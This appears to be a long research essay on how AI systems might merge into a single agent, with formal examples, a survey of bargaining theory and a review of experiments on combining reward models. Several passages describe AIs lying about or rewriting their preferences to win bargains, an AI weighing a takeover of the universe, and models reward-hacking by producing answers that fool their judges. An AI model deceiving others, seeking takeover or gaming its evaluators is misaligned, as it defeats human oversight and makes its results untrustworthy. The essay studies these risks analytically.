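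Dai replied that two AIs can use secure joint construction to build a third agent, so neither has to become the dictator. Ngo accepted that this could work if the AIs' code contained explicit utility functions. It would not help if the code was a neural network that neither side could interpret.

One commenter questioned whether coalitions need a theory of their own, since an ordinary agent can choose to listen to others and act as their coalition would want. Ngo compared this to saying that economics doesn't need the concept of a company because individuals could make separate contracts with one another. They could in principle, but it would be hard to understand company politics by studying each contract.

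### Lying about preferences, and rewriting them

Ngo later added a stronger objection, which applies even to AIs with explicit utility functions. A party can gain by misreporting its preferences, and it can pass an inspection by rewriting itself so that the lie becomes true. In his example, A demands more cake, claiming that it gets very angry without cake. This may be false at first, but A can use joint construction to turn itself into an agent that really does get angry.

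Suppose Alice and Bob are both AIs that value cake in proportion to their share, and neither gets any without a deal. Nash's rule divides the cake equally. Before the talks, Alice rewrites herself so that walking away with nothing is worth as much to her as 40% of the cake. If $x$ is her share, Nash's rule now maximizes

$$(x - 0.4)(1 - x)$$

and gives her 70%. By her original standards she has gained 20% of the cake, and the merged agent inherits the new preferences of an AI that no longer wants quite what it used to. If Bob does the same, they are back to an even split. If both go further, their demands can become incompatible.

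Dai answered that a merger should be based on each side's *real* utility function, which the other side could infer from records of how the AI was trained. He added that a superintelligent AI might already have a good idea of another's goals from its own knowledge and simulations. Ngo was unconvinced, because AIs get better at deceiving as they get better at detecting deception. He thought an AI's behavior from before it became so capable was not decisive either, since a later change might be sincere or just a better disguise. He also argued that an AI that could discover the other's real goals in this way would not need joint construction to prove them.

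Another reply was that AIs might develop a way to reveal their inner workings to anyone who does the same. The commenter compared this to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union knowingly left some of each other's spies in place. In a false alarm, those spies could reassure their own side that no attack was under way. This would be a good solution, but it assumes that the AIs can solve the problem Ngo had raised of how to prove what goals an uninterpretable network has.

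Economists have designed procedures that discourage exaggeration. In one by Peitler, each party proposes an option and states how much it is worth to each party, on a scale from 0 for no deal to 1 for that party's best outcome. If the proposals differ, the one with the highest total goes forward for approval. Suppose Red claims that its option is worth 0.8 to Blue. Blue can accept the option or take a payoff of 0.8 instead. If the option is worth only 0.6 to Blue, Blue takes the payoff and Red gets no more than it would have had without a deal. Red therefore gains nothing by inflating its claim. But Red has to know Blue's utility function to make an accurate claim, and the procedure doesn't stop Blue from rewriting its preferences before the talks begin.

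### Pressure to simplify values

Dai also worried about what would happen if expected-utility maximizers could merge easily. Other agents, perhaps including humans or AIs that share human values, would then have a reason to turn themselves into maximizers, either to join the winning group or to defend themselves against it. They would probably do this before they understood what their utility functions should be.

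For example, an AI might want to act on human values but be unsure what they imply. While it investigates, its rivals merge and grow stronger. It can stay out and risk losing everything, or write down its best guess and join them. If the guess leaves out something important, the merged agent may never correct the omission.

At first Ngo didn't expect AIs with explicit utility functions to be competitive enough to matter. He compared them to the hand-written symbolic AI systems that lost out to neural networks. Then he thought of human examples. Companies come close to having an explicit goal, shareholder value, which helps them raise money and merge. Royal marriages could unite countries, such as those that became Spain, because everyone treated a complicated country's interests as those of its royal family. If a small council decided the future of AI, a dictatorship could join in exchange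 for a seat for its dictator, while a democracy would be more divided about giving its leader so much power.

These examples persuaded Ngo that the pressure is real, and he accepted Dai's description of his own project as a search for ways to resist it. He thinks *legibility* (how easily others can understand an agent's goals) matters more than whether the agent maximizes expected utility. A neural network might be a perfect maximizer internally and still be hard to merge with because nobody can tell what it maximizes.

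Dai doubted that the pressure could be resisted, because the human form of agency is unlikely to be the best at building coalitions. Ngo gave three reasons for hope. The universe is large enough to leave plenty of room for deals that benefit everyone. Most agents don't want their goals simplified, so they share an interest in limiting this kind of competition. Finally, powerful agents could keep spending some of their resources on the values of their less powerful ancestors, so that each generation has less reason to fight the next. Ngo calls this a "generational contract".

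The size of the universe did not reassure another commenter, who values resources roughly in proportion to their amount and so would always want more. The commenter saw a better reason not to simplify human values. An AI could keep humans alive and later return their resources, a goal that is fairly simple to state even though human values are complicated. The commenter also thought that an agent with complicated values would need only slightly more resources to launch space probes. If so, it could compete now and work out its values later, provided it got its resources back.

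### Two ways to pool agents

In September 2025, Lee, Kondor and Ngo published a mathematical theory of agents composed of other agents in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They describe each agent by the probabilities it gives to different outcomes, with higher probabilities for outcomes it wants more. An agent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of that probability. They chose this definition because training rewards a language model for giving a high log-probability to the text it sees.

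They compare two ways of combining agents. *Linear pooling* takes a weighted average of the agents' probabilities, and *logarithmic pooling* multiplies them in the way that Dietrich's rule multiplies beliefs. Suppose Red and Blue both mostly favor a compromise, but each has a different second choice:

| | Red's second choice | Compromise | Blue's second choice | Red's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
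| Red alone | 10% | 89% | 1% | −0.38 |
| Blue alone | 1% | 89% | 10% | |
| Linear pool | 5.5% | 89% | 5.5% | −0.48 |
| Logarithmic pool | 3.3% | 93.4% | 3.3% | −0.34 |

Red and Blue are each worse off in the linear pool than alone, but better off in the logarithmic pool. Logarithmic pooling multiplies the agents' probabilities, which shifts the pool toward what both favor and away from anything that either strongly dislikes. Lee and colleagues proved that linear pooling can never make one agent better off without making another worse off. They compare it to picking a dictator at random. Logarithmic pooling can benefit every agent if there are at least three possible outcomes, but not if there are only two, because making one more likely then makes the other less likely. Some sets of agents are incompatible, meaning that at least one is worse off under any weights.

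In this model, utilities are the logarithms of probabilities, so multiplying the probabilities means adding the utilities. Logarithmic pooling therefore corresponds to a weighted sum of utilities rather than a product, and Lee and colleagues cite Harsanyi as a precedent for the sum.

The gains also depend on how the agents behave alone. Red picks outcomes at random according to its probabilities, so 11% of the time it doesn't get its favorite outcome, the compromise. If Red always chose the compromise, its utility would be −0.12, which is better than it gets from either pool. An expected-utility maximizer with full control would always choose its favorite outcome, so it could never gain by joining a pool. Two AIs might still want to merge because neither has full control, but this model leaves out the conflict between them.

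Another result is that an agent made up of subagents can gain from joining a pool while one of those subagents loses. A country or company could therefore benefit from a merger by its own standards even though the merger leaves some of the interests it represents worse off.

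## From 2024: does a merged agent keep the protection that many value holders give?

A merger can benefit every AI that joins it and still be bad for everyone else. The hope for everyone else was error-blunting, the idea that if many agents hold power, no single mistake about values decides the future. In 2024, Carlsmith looked for a good argument that having many value holders provides this protection, and did not find one. The protection might work in at least four ways. A merged agent still gives some weight to each party's values, and it averages out the parties' independent errors better than separate AIs would. But it has no rivals to limit what it does, and its mistakes are much harder to correct later.

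### Carlsmith's doubts

Carlsmith considers a future in which many AIs hold power, none of them has exactly your values, and you have no power. *Multipolar value fragility* is the claim that the future will be worth very little to you once these AIs have intensely optimized it.

One argument for this claim is that a multipolar world is equivalent to a unipolar one. If the AIs merge, or bargain so well that they act as one agent, ordinary value fragility applies to them. Carlsmith replies that the argument is partly a prediction about what real AIs would do, so it needs its own evidence.

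In another argument, the AIs stay separate and divide the universe. Each optimizes its own part as intensely as a single ruler would have, so one part fills with staples, another with thumbtacks, and the rest with other office supplies. Carlsmith grants that this might be better than a universe full of one product, but asks how much better.

Carlsmith then looks for reasons why many people expect multipolarity to help. One is that with more AIs in power, there is a better chance that one of them shares your values. But in that case your values do hold some power, and an exact match may be unlikely however many AIs there are. A second is that rivals might keep each AI below 90% of the utility it could otherwise reach, and the damage might come only from pushing on to 99.9999%. Carlsmith could not think of a convincing example, and an AI with rivals still does the best it can with the options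 it has. A third is that AIs that constantly have to deal with one another might create something healthier than a world divided into separate private domains. Carlsmith thinks this idea deserves more study, but it is unclear why the result would be better by your standards.

Two readers offered better explanations. The first said that when one mind has slightly wrong values, nothing outside it can correct them, while a group is more likely to notice what one member has overlooked. Agents who live among others also have reasons to reward helpful behavior and punish the opposite. This reader suspected that value is only moderately fragile, so having several chances to get it right makes a big difference. The second reader imagined a completely selfish person. Laws and moral norms let this person live reasonably well, even though the rest of the world has different values and is billions of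 times more powerful.

Both explanations apply only to agents that have to get along with others. A merged agent in control of everything needs no one else's approval, and Dai had already argued that it would need no law to keep the peace. A merger is also the tightest coalition possible. The commenter on Carlsmith's earlier essay who welcomed population growth thought that living alongside billions of AIs might be fine too, but that it could end very badly if they formed a natural coalition against humans.

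### How bad are small errors?

This matters only if slightly wrong values are disastrous, which Grace (2022) doubts in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. People probably have somewhat different values even after careful reflection, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went, so human values are a region, not a single point. If an AI's values fall inside that region, we should expect a future it controls to be no worse than one controlled by some other human. Whether an AI's values are good enough then depends on how large its errors will be and how large an error is tolerable, and nobody knows either.

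Grace compares Yudkowsky's examples, which each delete a whole component of human value, to a face without a nose. Such a face looks wrong, but AI systems that learn from photographs almost never leave out the nose, though a child drawing from memory might. Grace suspects the worry made more sense in 2009, when people expected to write down an AI's values by hand. The one large exception is that training might produce an AI that only pretends to have learned the intended values, and its real values could then be almost anything.

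Carlsmith has similar doubts. An AI might try to be helpful, harmless and honest but have a slightly odd idea of what each means. It is far from clear how hard such an AI would have to optimize before it did something terrible. Value fragility can also fail if an agent cares, even a little, about others getting what they want.

On the other side, Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill argue in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that people's current agreement is a poor guide to whether they will agree in the future. Classical and negative utilitarians, for example, agree in daily life but want very different universes. Even two people who both wanted to maximize pleasure would still have to agree on which experiences are best and what kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently.

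Error-blunting matters most if the truth lies between these positions, because a merger of nearly aligned AIs will turn out fine if small errors are harmless, and dividing the universe among ten slightly wrong AIs will still leave every region ruined if all errors are ruinous.

Grace describes another region of values, probably larger than the range of human values. It contains all the values whose holders behave acceptably because it is in their interest. Even very cruel people do little harm most of the time for this reason. An AI with values in this region is safe only as long as others can reward or punish it, and after a merger there may be nobody left who can.

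### A share for more values

Together, two AIs may care about more of what humans value than either does alone. Suppose human value depends on four goods, a, b, c and d, which might be happiness, knowledge, friendship and novelty, and there are 100 units of resources to spend on them. The value of a future is the sum of the square roots of the amounts spent on each good, so each extra unit spent on a good adds less than the one before. One AI values only a and b, and the other values only b and c. Both use the same square-root rule.

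| Who decides | a | b | c | d | Human value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first AI alone | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| A merged agent with equal weights | 16.7 | 66.7 | 16.7 | 0 | 16.3 |
| Each AI controls half | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 0 | 17.3 |
| Humans | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 20 |

In the third row, each AI spends a third of its half on b and the rest on the good that only it values. This is an equilibrium because neither AI can do better by changing its own spending.

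The merged agent keeps some of the protection. It is better for humans than a single AI because it gives c a share. Humans would do better still if the AIs stayed separate, but both AIs prefer to merge, which raises each one's utility from 11.5 to 12.2. The merged agent counts b twice, once for each AI, and spends two-thirds of the resources on it. Separate AIs spend less on b because each hopes the other will fund it, and this free-riding happens to leave the goods in better balance. If they signed a contract to fund b together, they would spend exactly what the merged agent spends, so separate AIs are better for humans here only because they fail to cooperate.

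Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) derives the same pattern for a family of utility functions that includes square roots. Spending on a shared good is lowest when many agents hold power and can't coordinate, higher under a single ruler, and highest when many agents hold power and can coordinate. In the illustration, b gets 33, 50 and 67 units in these three cases.

This can be very good news if the shared good is worth having. In one of the paper's examples, 10 billion people have $100 trillion to spend. Each wants basic goods of their own, simulations of themselves, and "consensium", which stands for something everyone values, such as new civilizations full of happy people. Each person values their own simulations five billion times as much as consensium.

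| Who decides | Basic goods | Simulations | Consensium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| Everyone separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Everyone together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

When everyone acts together, consensium gets $10 billion for each dollar a person gives up, so even people who barely care about it want to join.

The same could happen when AIs merge. Suppose ten AIs have 10 units of resources each. Each AI gets 1 point for every unit spent on its favorite product and 0.2 points for every unit spent on human flourishing. If they act separately, each spends its 10 units on its own product and gets 10 points. A merged agent that weights the ten AIs equally scores a unit of any one product at 1 and a unit of flourishing at 10 × 0.2 = 2, so it spends all 100 units on flourishing, and each AI gets 20 points.

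A merger amplifies whatever values the parties share, good or bad. If the AIs had all mistakenly learned during training to value a crude imitation of happiness, the same arithmetic would lead the merged agent to devote all its resources to that imitation.

Good d gets nothing in any of the AI cases. If all four goods are essential, a future without d is worthless, so all three cases are equally bad and merging makes no difference. But if one AI valued a and b and the other valued c and d, both a merger and an even division would reach the ideal of 20.

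If a third AI cared only about d and had the same weight as each of the others, the merged agent would spend about 14 units on d, and human value would rise to 18.9. But if the third AI had only a tenth of that weight, d would get less than a fifth of a unit, and if returns did not diminish at all, d might get nothing. An AI that already controlled 5 units would refuse such a deal, using leverage that someone with no resources lacks. It would hold out for at least 56% of the weight of each of the others, the point at which the merged agent spends 5 units on d.

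The number of bargaining parties therefore matters. Forethought argues that if only a few people have power, it is less likely that any of them holds the correct moral view, and trade can't help a view that none of them holds. If even a small minority holds the correct view, trade may be enough. For example, people with common-sense values might be happy with a utopia in the Milky Way and let total utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible, have all the other galaxies.

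Such deals are harder between value holders who always want more resources, unless one use of them satisfies both. People who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might agree to create beings who are both blissful and wise. But two people who worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist, because no act of worship serves both gods. A merged agent would look for compromises that suit its parties, but would have no reason to look for one that also suits an outsider.

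### Averaging out errors

AIs that try to value the same things may each get them slightly wrong in different ways. A merged agent that adds up their utility functions in effect averages them, so some of the errors should cancel.

Suppose an AI's score for each option is the option's true value plus a random error. Both follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with the same spread. Among 1,000 options, the best has a true value about 3.24 standard deviations above average. An AI acting alone chooses the option with the highest score. On average, half of that score is error, so the option's true value is only 2.29 standard deviations above average, or 71% of the best available.

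In general, the share of the attainable value that the agent secures is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + v}}$$

where $v$ is the variance of the error in the final score divided by the variance of the true values. For one AI, $v$ is 1. Averaging ten independent errors cuts it to 0.1. If half of each AI's error variance comes from a mistake they all share, averaging reduces only the other half, and $v$ is 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55.

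| Whose scores the agent uses | Share of attainable value |
|---|---|
| One AI | 71% |
| Ten AIs with independent errors | 95% |
| Ten AIs that share half their error variance | 80% |
| Any number of AIs that share half their error variance | At most 82% |

Merging improves the outcome in this case. Ten separate AIs, each choosing for a tenth of the universe, would still secure only 71% on average, because each would rely on its own scores.

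The benefit shrinks if the weights are unequal. If one of the ten AIs has ten times the weight of each of the others, the share falls from 95% to 88%. It could fall back to 71% if the weights shift over time to whichever AI makes the best predictions, until only one has any weight.

Shared errors are a bigger problem. AIs that learned from the same text by similar methods may share most of their errors, a problem that also arises in experiments with averaged reward models. Good d is an extreme case, because if every AI gives it no value, the average also gives it none, however many AIs there are.

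The result also depends on the bell curve, which makes huge errors extremely rare. An option can then get a very high score only if it is good *and* the AI overrates it. The share stays at 71% however many options there are, so searching through more options always leads to a better choice. The extremal Goodhart argument, in which an intense search ends up with something no better than a random option, does not hold here because it requires errors with *heavy tails*, where huge errors are rare but still much more common than huge differences in true value.

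When errors have heavy tails, averaging may not help. Suppose there are a million options, and each of ten AIs overrates a different one by 1,000 to 2,000 points. Averaging reduces each error to between 100 and 200 points. But if one point is one standard deviation of true value, the best option is only about 5 points better than average. The merged agent therefore picks the option with the largest error, which is probably about as good as a random one. Adding more AIs makes each error smaller but also adds more errors to choose from. For the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution, these effects cancel exactly, so an average of ten errors is just as likely to be huge as a single error.

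An agent that used the median of the ten scores would ignore one AI's wild mistake. But the AIs have a reason to prefer a weighted sum: by Harsanyi's theorem, an agent that doesn't maximize one will sometimes choose against the wishes of every party. Each AI would also bargain to keep what humans regard as its errors in the compromise objective, because to the AI they are part of what it wants.

### Limits on extremes

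Separate agents also limit one another directly. If one starts doing something the others hate, they can refuse to trade with it, punish it or fight it. A merged agent with no rivals faces none of this, so any limits have to come from its own utility function.

A utility function with diminishing returns to resources would give an AI less reason to fight for more of them. Carlsmith describes an AI that can get 99% of the utility available to it from a very small amount of resources and needs whole galaxies only for the last 1%. This AI has much less reason to fight for the galaxies than a paperclip maximizer does.

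Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, propose training AIs to be like this. They suggest a utility function such as

$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-0.01w}$$

where $w$ is the AI's wealth in dollars. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and gets nothing if it fails. If its utility is proportional to its resources, humans would have to offer it more than half the universe to keep it from trying. An AI with Thornley and MacAskill's utility function would settle for about $394, even if it saw only a 51% chance that humans would pay. Spread over time, this is about 10 cents a day.

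Such an AI would also be very hard to persuade to merge. With $1,000 secured, its utility is already 0.99995 out of a possible 1. If a failed merger would leave it with nothing, it would turn down half the universe unless it was at least 99.995% sure that the other AI was not cheating. Inspecting a successor may never give that much certainty.

Thornley and MacAskill expect AIs that think carefully about this preference to keep it. An AI that has it is still an expected-utility maximizer, so the coherence theorems give it no reason to change, and it doesn't become more willing to gamble as it gets richer. It is less certain that developers can train an AI to have the preference. They can offer an AI gambles over small sums, but they can't safely offer it a real chance to take over the world. In the first experiments on language models, risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially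 to higher stakes. The method also requires the AI to believe that humans are more likely to pay it than its rebellion is to succeed, so it fails for an AI that is nearly certain it would win.

Diminishing returns restrain a merged agent only if all the parties have them. Suppose Red has Thornley and MacAskill's utility function and Blue wants as many paperclips as possible. With any ordinary weights, the merged agent sets aside a modest sum for Red and turns the rest of the universe into paperclips.

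Separate AIs could reach much the same outcome through trade. Forethought expects agents with diminishing returns to trade most of their resources to agents whose returns don't diminish. For example, a cautious agent might give up its claim to distant galaxies, which aliens may already have settled, in return for guaranteed resources near Earth. But the cautious agent would still control its own territory and could object to what its neighbors did.

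### Correcting mistakes later

If many agents hold power, one of them may eventually notice a mistake and persuade or force the others to fix it. Forethought points out that much past moral progress happened because the people who suffered an injustice organized, protested and went on strike. This doesn't work for those who can't speak up, such as chickens in factory farms or digital minds designed never to complain. It also wouldn't work against a merged agent that needed nothing from anyone.

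*Lock-in* occurs when some feature of the world, such as a set of values, becomes fixed for a very long time. A common objection, discussed in MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), is that the effects of present actions fade over long periods unless they prevent extinction. In a summary of the argument, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, MacAskill replies that several developments could make such effects last, and that they are fairly likely within our lifetimes. They include institutions enforced by advanced AI, a global concentration of power, the settlement of space, the first immortal beings, and minds that can permanently modify themselves. MacAskill is not very confident that any of these will happen.

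A merger of the leading AIs could involve most of them at once, and it would be unusually hard to undo because the AIs' agreement would include making it permanent. As Dai saw with corrigible AIs, Red has little reason to hand its resources to a successor whose goal someone else could change later. The AIs therefore have less reason to merge if the resulting agent would be easier to correct.

The AIs could write some correction into the agreement by telling the merged agent to work out what each of them would have wanted after more reflection, and to pursue that instead. This would fix mistakes that the AIs would eventually recognize, but it would add good d only if one of them would eventually have come to value it.

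Having more independent minds is a clear advantage here. Suppose ten AIs each control 10 units, none of them values d, and each has a 20% chance of realizing later that d matters. The chance that at least one realizes this is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. That AI can then spend its own 10 units on d without asking anyone.

A merged agent that reflected only once would have a 20% chance. It could do better by running ten independent investigations, but the parties would have to plan for this in the agreement and decide how much to spend on a conclusion that one investigation reached and the other nine rejected. An agent that maximized a weighted sum of the AIs' original utility functions would spend nothing on that conclusion.

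Staying separate does not guarantee that anyone will correct mistakes. Ten AIs could each lock in their own values, or create an institution that enforces a permanent treaty between them. If they divided the universe into easily defended regions, none of them could stop a neighbor from filling its region with something horrible. Separation keeps correction possible only if the AIs can still change their minds or influence one another.

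### What staying separate costs

The case for keeping AIs separate assumes that they waste few resources on rivalry. In the four-goods illustration, two separate AIs that wasted nothing this way produced more human value than a merged agent, 17.3 against 16.3. If weapons, guards and failed negotiations use up more than a ninth of the resources, the merged agent is better for humans too.

If a war destroyed a quarter of the resources, as in the example of the two galaxies, and the AIs then divided what was left, human value would be 15.0. If one AI won the war and took everything, human value would be 12.2.

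Some ways to encourage compromise don't require a merger. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) suggested moral tolerance, democracy, trade and global governance, with the aim of helping people who want to reduce suffering.

Threats could be worse than waste. Forethought gives the example of Bob, who cares a lot about animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob hands over resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob may wish that Alice had never existed. Even if agents used only a small share of resources to carry out such threats, this could cancel most of the good in the future. For example, if a unit of resources used to cause harm does 100 times as much damage as a unit used well does good, the harm from using 1% of resources to carry out threats would outweigh the good from the other 99%.

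A merger would end threats between its parties, but each would have reason to make threats beforehand to get a larger weight in the merged utility function. People with the right moral views might get a smaller one, because they are less likely to threaten anyone.

Forethought recommends a compromise between merger and full independence. Many people would hold power, but a government could tax them to pay for goods that most of them value. They would keep the rest of their resources and could change their votes if they changed their minds.

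Voluntary contracts have a free-rider problem, so they may not make the government unnecessary. If a contract takes effect only when everyone signs, a single refusal blocks it. If it takes effect when 90% sign, each person hopes to be among the 10% who don't have to contribute. An AI might even rewrite itself to stop caring about the shared good so that nobody would ask it to contribute. If every AI did this, the good would get no funding.

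A government that can tax can also ban things. Forethought warns that under majority rule, the majority could ban things that it doesn't care about but a minority values highly. If only one AI in ten cared about good d, the other nine could vote to stop it from spending anything on d.

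## Experiments on combined reward functions and averaged models

Nobody has yet had two goal-directed AIs bargain over a compromise objective and build a successor to pursue it. In the nearest experiments, researchers combine several imperfect measures of what people want, then optimize the combination. This reduces errors that appear in only one measure, but errors common to all of them remain, whether the measures are averaged or any one of them can veto a result. Experiments that merge models directly, by averaging their parameters, show a similar pattern.

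### When the score rises and the quality falls

Because people can't rate every answer that a language model produces during training, developers collect human judgments of some answers and train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict what people would prefer. The language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the learned reward as a surrogate for the underlying utility that the developers care about, so a reward model is much like a slightly wrong utility function.

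*Over-optimization* occurs when the score keeps rising while the real quality falls. Researchers also call it *reward hacking* when the model raises its score by exploiting mistakes in the reward.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small language model on school mathematics problems without using the correct answers. Four models, including the one in training, judged whether each solution was correct, and the reward was the average of their scores. Accuracy rose at first, then fell while the reward kept rising, because the model had found formulaic arguments that most of the evaluators accepted even when the answer was wrong.

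In a version with a single evaluator, giving it the correct answers to 1% of the problems largely prevented the collapse and helped more than adding three evaluators.

### An average or a veto

Averaging the scores corresponds to a merged agent that gives every party equal weight. Using only the lowest score is like giving each party a veto, since one low score makes the combined score low. A third rule takes the average and subtracts a penalty when the scores disagree. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) shows that all three are approximations or limiting cases of a single formula.

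The veto looked promising in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), which used a large reward model as a stand-in for human preferences. This model labeled pairs of answers, and in one version of the experiment the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. They then trained five much smaller reward models on the same labels, each with a different random seed. The small models were used to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers, and the large model scored the winner.

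All three rules did better than a single small model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped ones. With flipped labels, averaging led to over-optimization, because one model that greatly overrates an answer can raise the average. The veto and the disagreement penalty did not lead to over-optimization. When the researchers trained a language model on the combined reward instead of picking among finished answers, these two rules reduced over-optimization, but eliminating it also required a small penalty for drifting from the model's original behavior.

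Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a more negative conclusion using human judgments and real examples of reward hacking. For each task and model size, they fine-tuned each of five separately pretrained models five times, producing 25 reward models. In one test, they used reward models to choose among summaries of online posts, then used a larger reward model to compare the chosen summary with one from the original language model.

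| Reward used to choose the summary | How often the chosen summary won |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Average of five with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Average of five with different pretraining | 90% |

Combining reward models worked better when they were more diverse, but they still had errors in common. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant on a combined reward, the share of its answers written as lists grew to about 50%, compared with 8% of the answers people had preferred. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. Every reward model in the group gave higher scores for these changes, so combining the models didn't prevent them. The veto generally did worse than the other rules, though it slightly outperformed averaging for smaller models on one task.

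A 2026 experiment is harder on the veto. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a small model answer school mathematics problems, judge its own answers, and train on those judgments. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Zhou then showed the wrong answers to judges from two other model families and tried a rule under which all three judges had to accept:

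| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself (Qwen) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma | 76% | 92% |
| All three must accept | 44% | 55% |

These figures come from the mildest of three runs. Across the runs, the veto let through an average of 65% of the wrong answers after training. Training the model directly against the veto didn't solve the problem either.

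Zhou's explanation is that all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. If each judge is more likely to accept an answer the more plausible it looks, the same is true of any rule for combining their votes in which an extra vote to accept never counts against an answer. Averages, majority votes and vetoes are all rules of this kind. If training produces wrong answers that every judge accepts, no such rule will reject them.

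Making the judge solve the problem before it used the proposed answer cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 72% to 1.2%. This suggests that, in a merger, an independent way of checking a decision may matter more than the number of parties who can block it.

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by having the model answer without reasoning first. The gap between the judge's verdicts and the truth can't exceed the share of questions the model gets wrong, and the gap fell to roughly 10 percentage points when the model reasoned step by step. Today's leading models get few school mathematics questions wrong, so their gap there would be small, but they could still fail this way on problems they find hard.

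A veto that works can also be too cautious. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) warns that too much caution leads training to exclude good behavior along with bad. Some researchers still think the caution is worthwhile, and *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) bases a new training method on the worst case.

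### Counting independent opinions

Averaging has a sound mathematical basis. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) includes a theorem on how quickly the average of reward models from different training runs reduces reward hacking. But the benefit depends on how closely their errors are related. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula for the number of independent judges that a panel of $J$ judges is worth:

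$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. This is slightly higher than in the earlier averaging illustration, where the AIs shared half of their error variance. The true correlation may be lower, because they measured errors against another AI judge, and that judge's mistakes look like errors that all four share.

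Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, and at that level even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones.

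Afrin and Shihab also compared ways of combining five judges on 120 mathematics problems, each with 32 candidate answers from a weak model. Only 44 problems had a correct candidate. The veto picked a correct answer for 13 problems, the average for 12 and the best single judge for 9. These differences are too small to show that any rule is better. Across all possible panels, though, five judges did modestly better than one.

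Disagreement among the judges doesn't reveal the errors they share. If every judge overrates an answer by the same amount, the differences between their scores stay the same. Afrin and Shihab proved that nobody can detect such an error from the scores alone without further assumptions. Two AIs that inspect each other before a merger would have the same difficulty, because their agreement about a value is no evidence that humans share it.

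Optimization can also turn a mild shared doubt into a firm rule. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) describes training two language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with other models as judges. The judges were somewhat less confident about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, than about those of present-day ones. The 750 training questions included 12 about former states that the untrained model answered correctly. A strict majority vote of five judges rejected 10 or 11 of those answers.

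On questions that had not appeared in training, one of the trained models then refused to name 85% of the former capitals it had known, and the other refused 95%. They hadn't forgotten the answers, since models trained with single judges usually gave the right capital when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know". Overall accuracy and refusal rates didn't reveal the problem, because the models refused less often on other kinds of question. A merged agent could likewise seem sound on average despite having given up something that all its parties slightly undervalued.

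### Missing features and wrong weights

The simplest error that reward functions can share is to omit something people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied this mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their main example, a system recommends content, and people's utility is the sum of four features: ad revenue, engagement quality, variety and community well-being. To represent limited attention and space, the example caps the sum of the squares of the four levels at 100.

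If no feature can fall below zero, the arithmetic is the same as in the four-goods illustration, and a system that optimizes only two features again ends up at 14.1 out of 20. When the system starts with plenty of variety and well-being, optimizing ad revenue and engagement raises the total at first, then lowers it below where it started. The same happens with any other pair of features.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved more generally that, under two conditions, optimizing any fixed objective that omits a feature eventually pushes human welfare below any given level. The conditions are that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and that the omitted feature can fall low enough. The optimizer may therefore actively reduce an omitted feature, rather than just give it no resources, because doing so can raise the objective.

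They suggest two remedies, which work best together. The system can leave unchanged the features that its objective omits, and people can keep revising the objective as the world changes. People could not use the second remedy on a merged agent whose parties had made its objective permanent.

A merger of many AIs might include every feature humans value and still go wrong. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) consider an AI that values all the features humans do but trades them off differently. For example, an AI that runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction could still serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely. They proved that, if the possible outcomes are bounded, then for any point on the Pareto frontier between the features, however bad for humans, some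 objective that rewards every feature leads the optimizer there.

The theorem shows such objectives exist, but it doesn't show that training or bargaining is likely to produce one. The damage also depends on the size of the error and the shape of the frontier. Suppose a merged agent values the same four goods as humans but gives two of them four times the weight of the others. With square-root returns, it spends about 47 units on each favored good and 3 on each of the others, and human value is 17.1 out of a possible 20. If returns did not diminish, it would spend nothing on the other two.

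### Averaging the insides of models

Developers often combine two neural networks by averaging their *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts. Both models usually start from the same base model, so the method averages the changes that each one's further training made:

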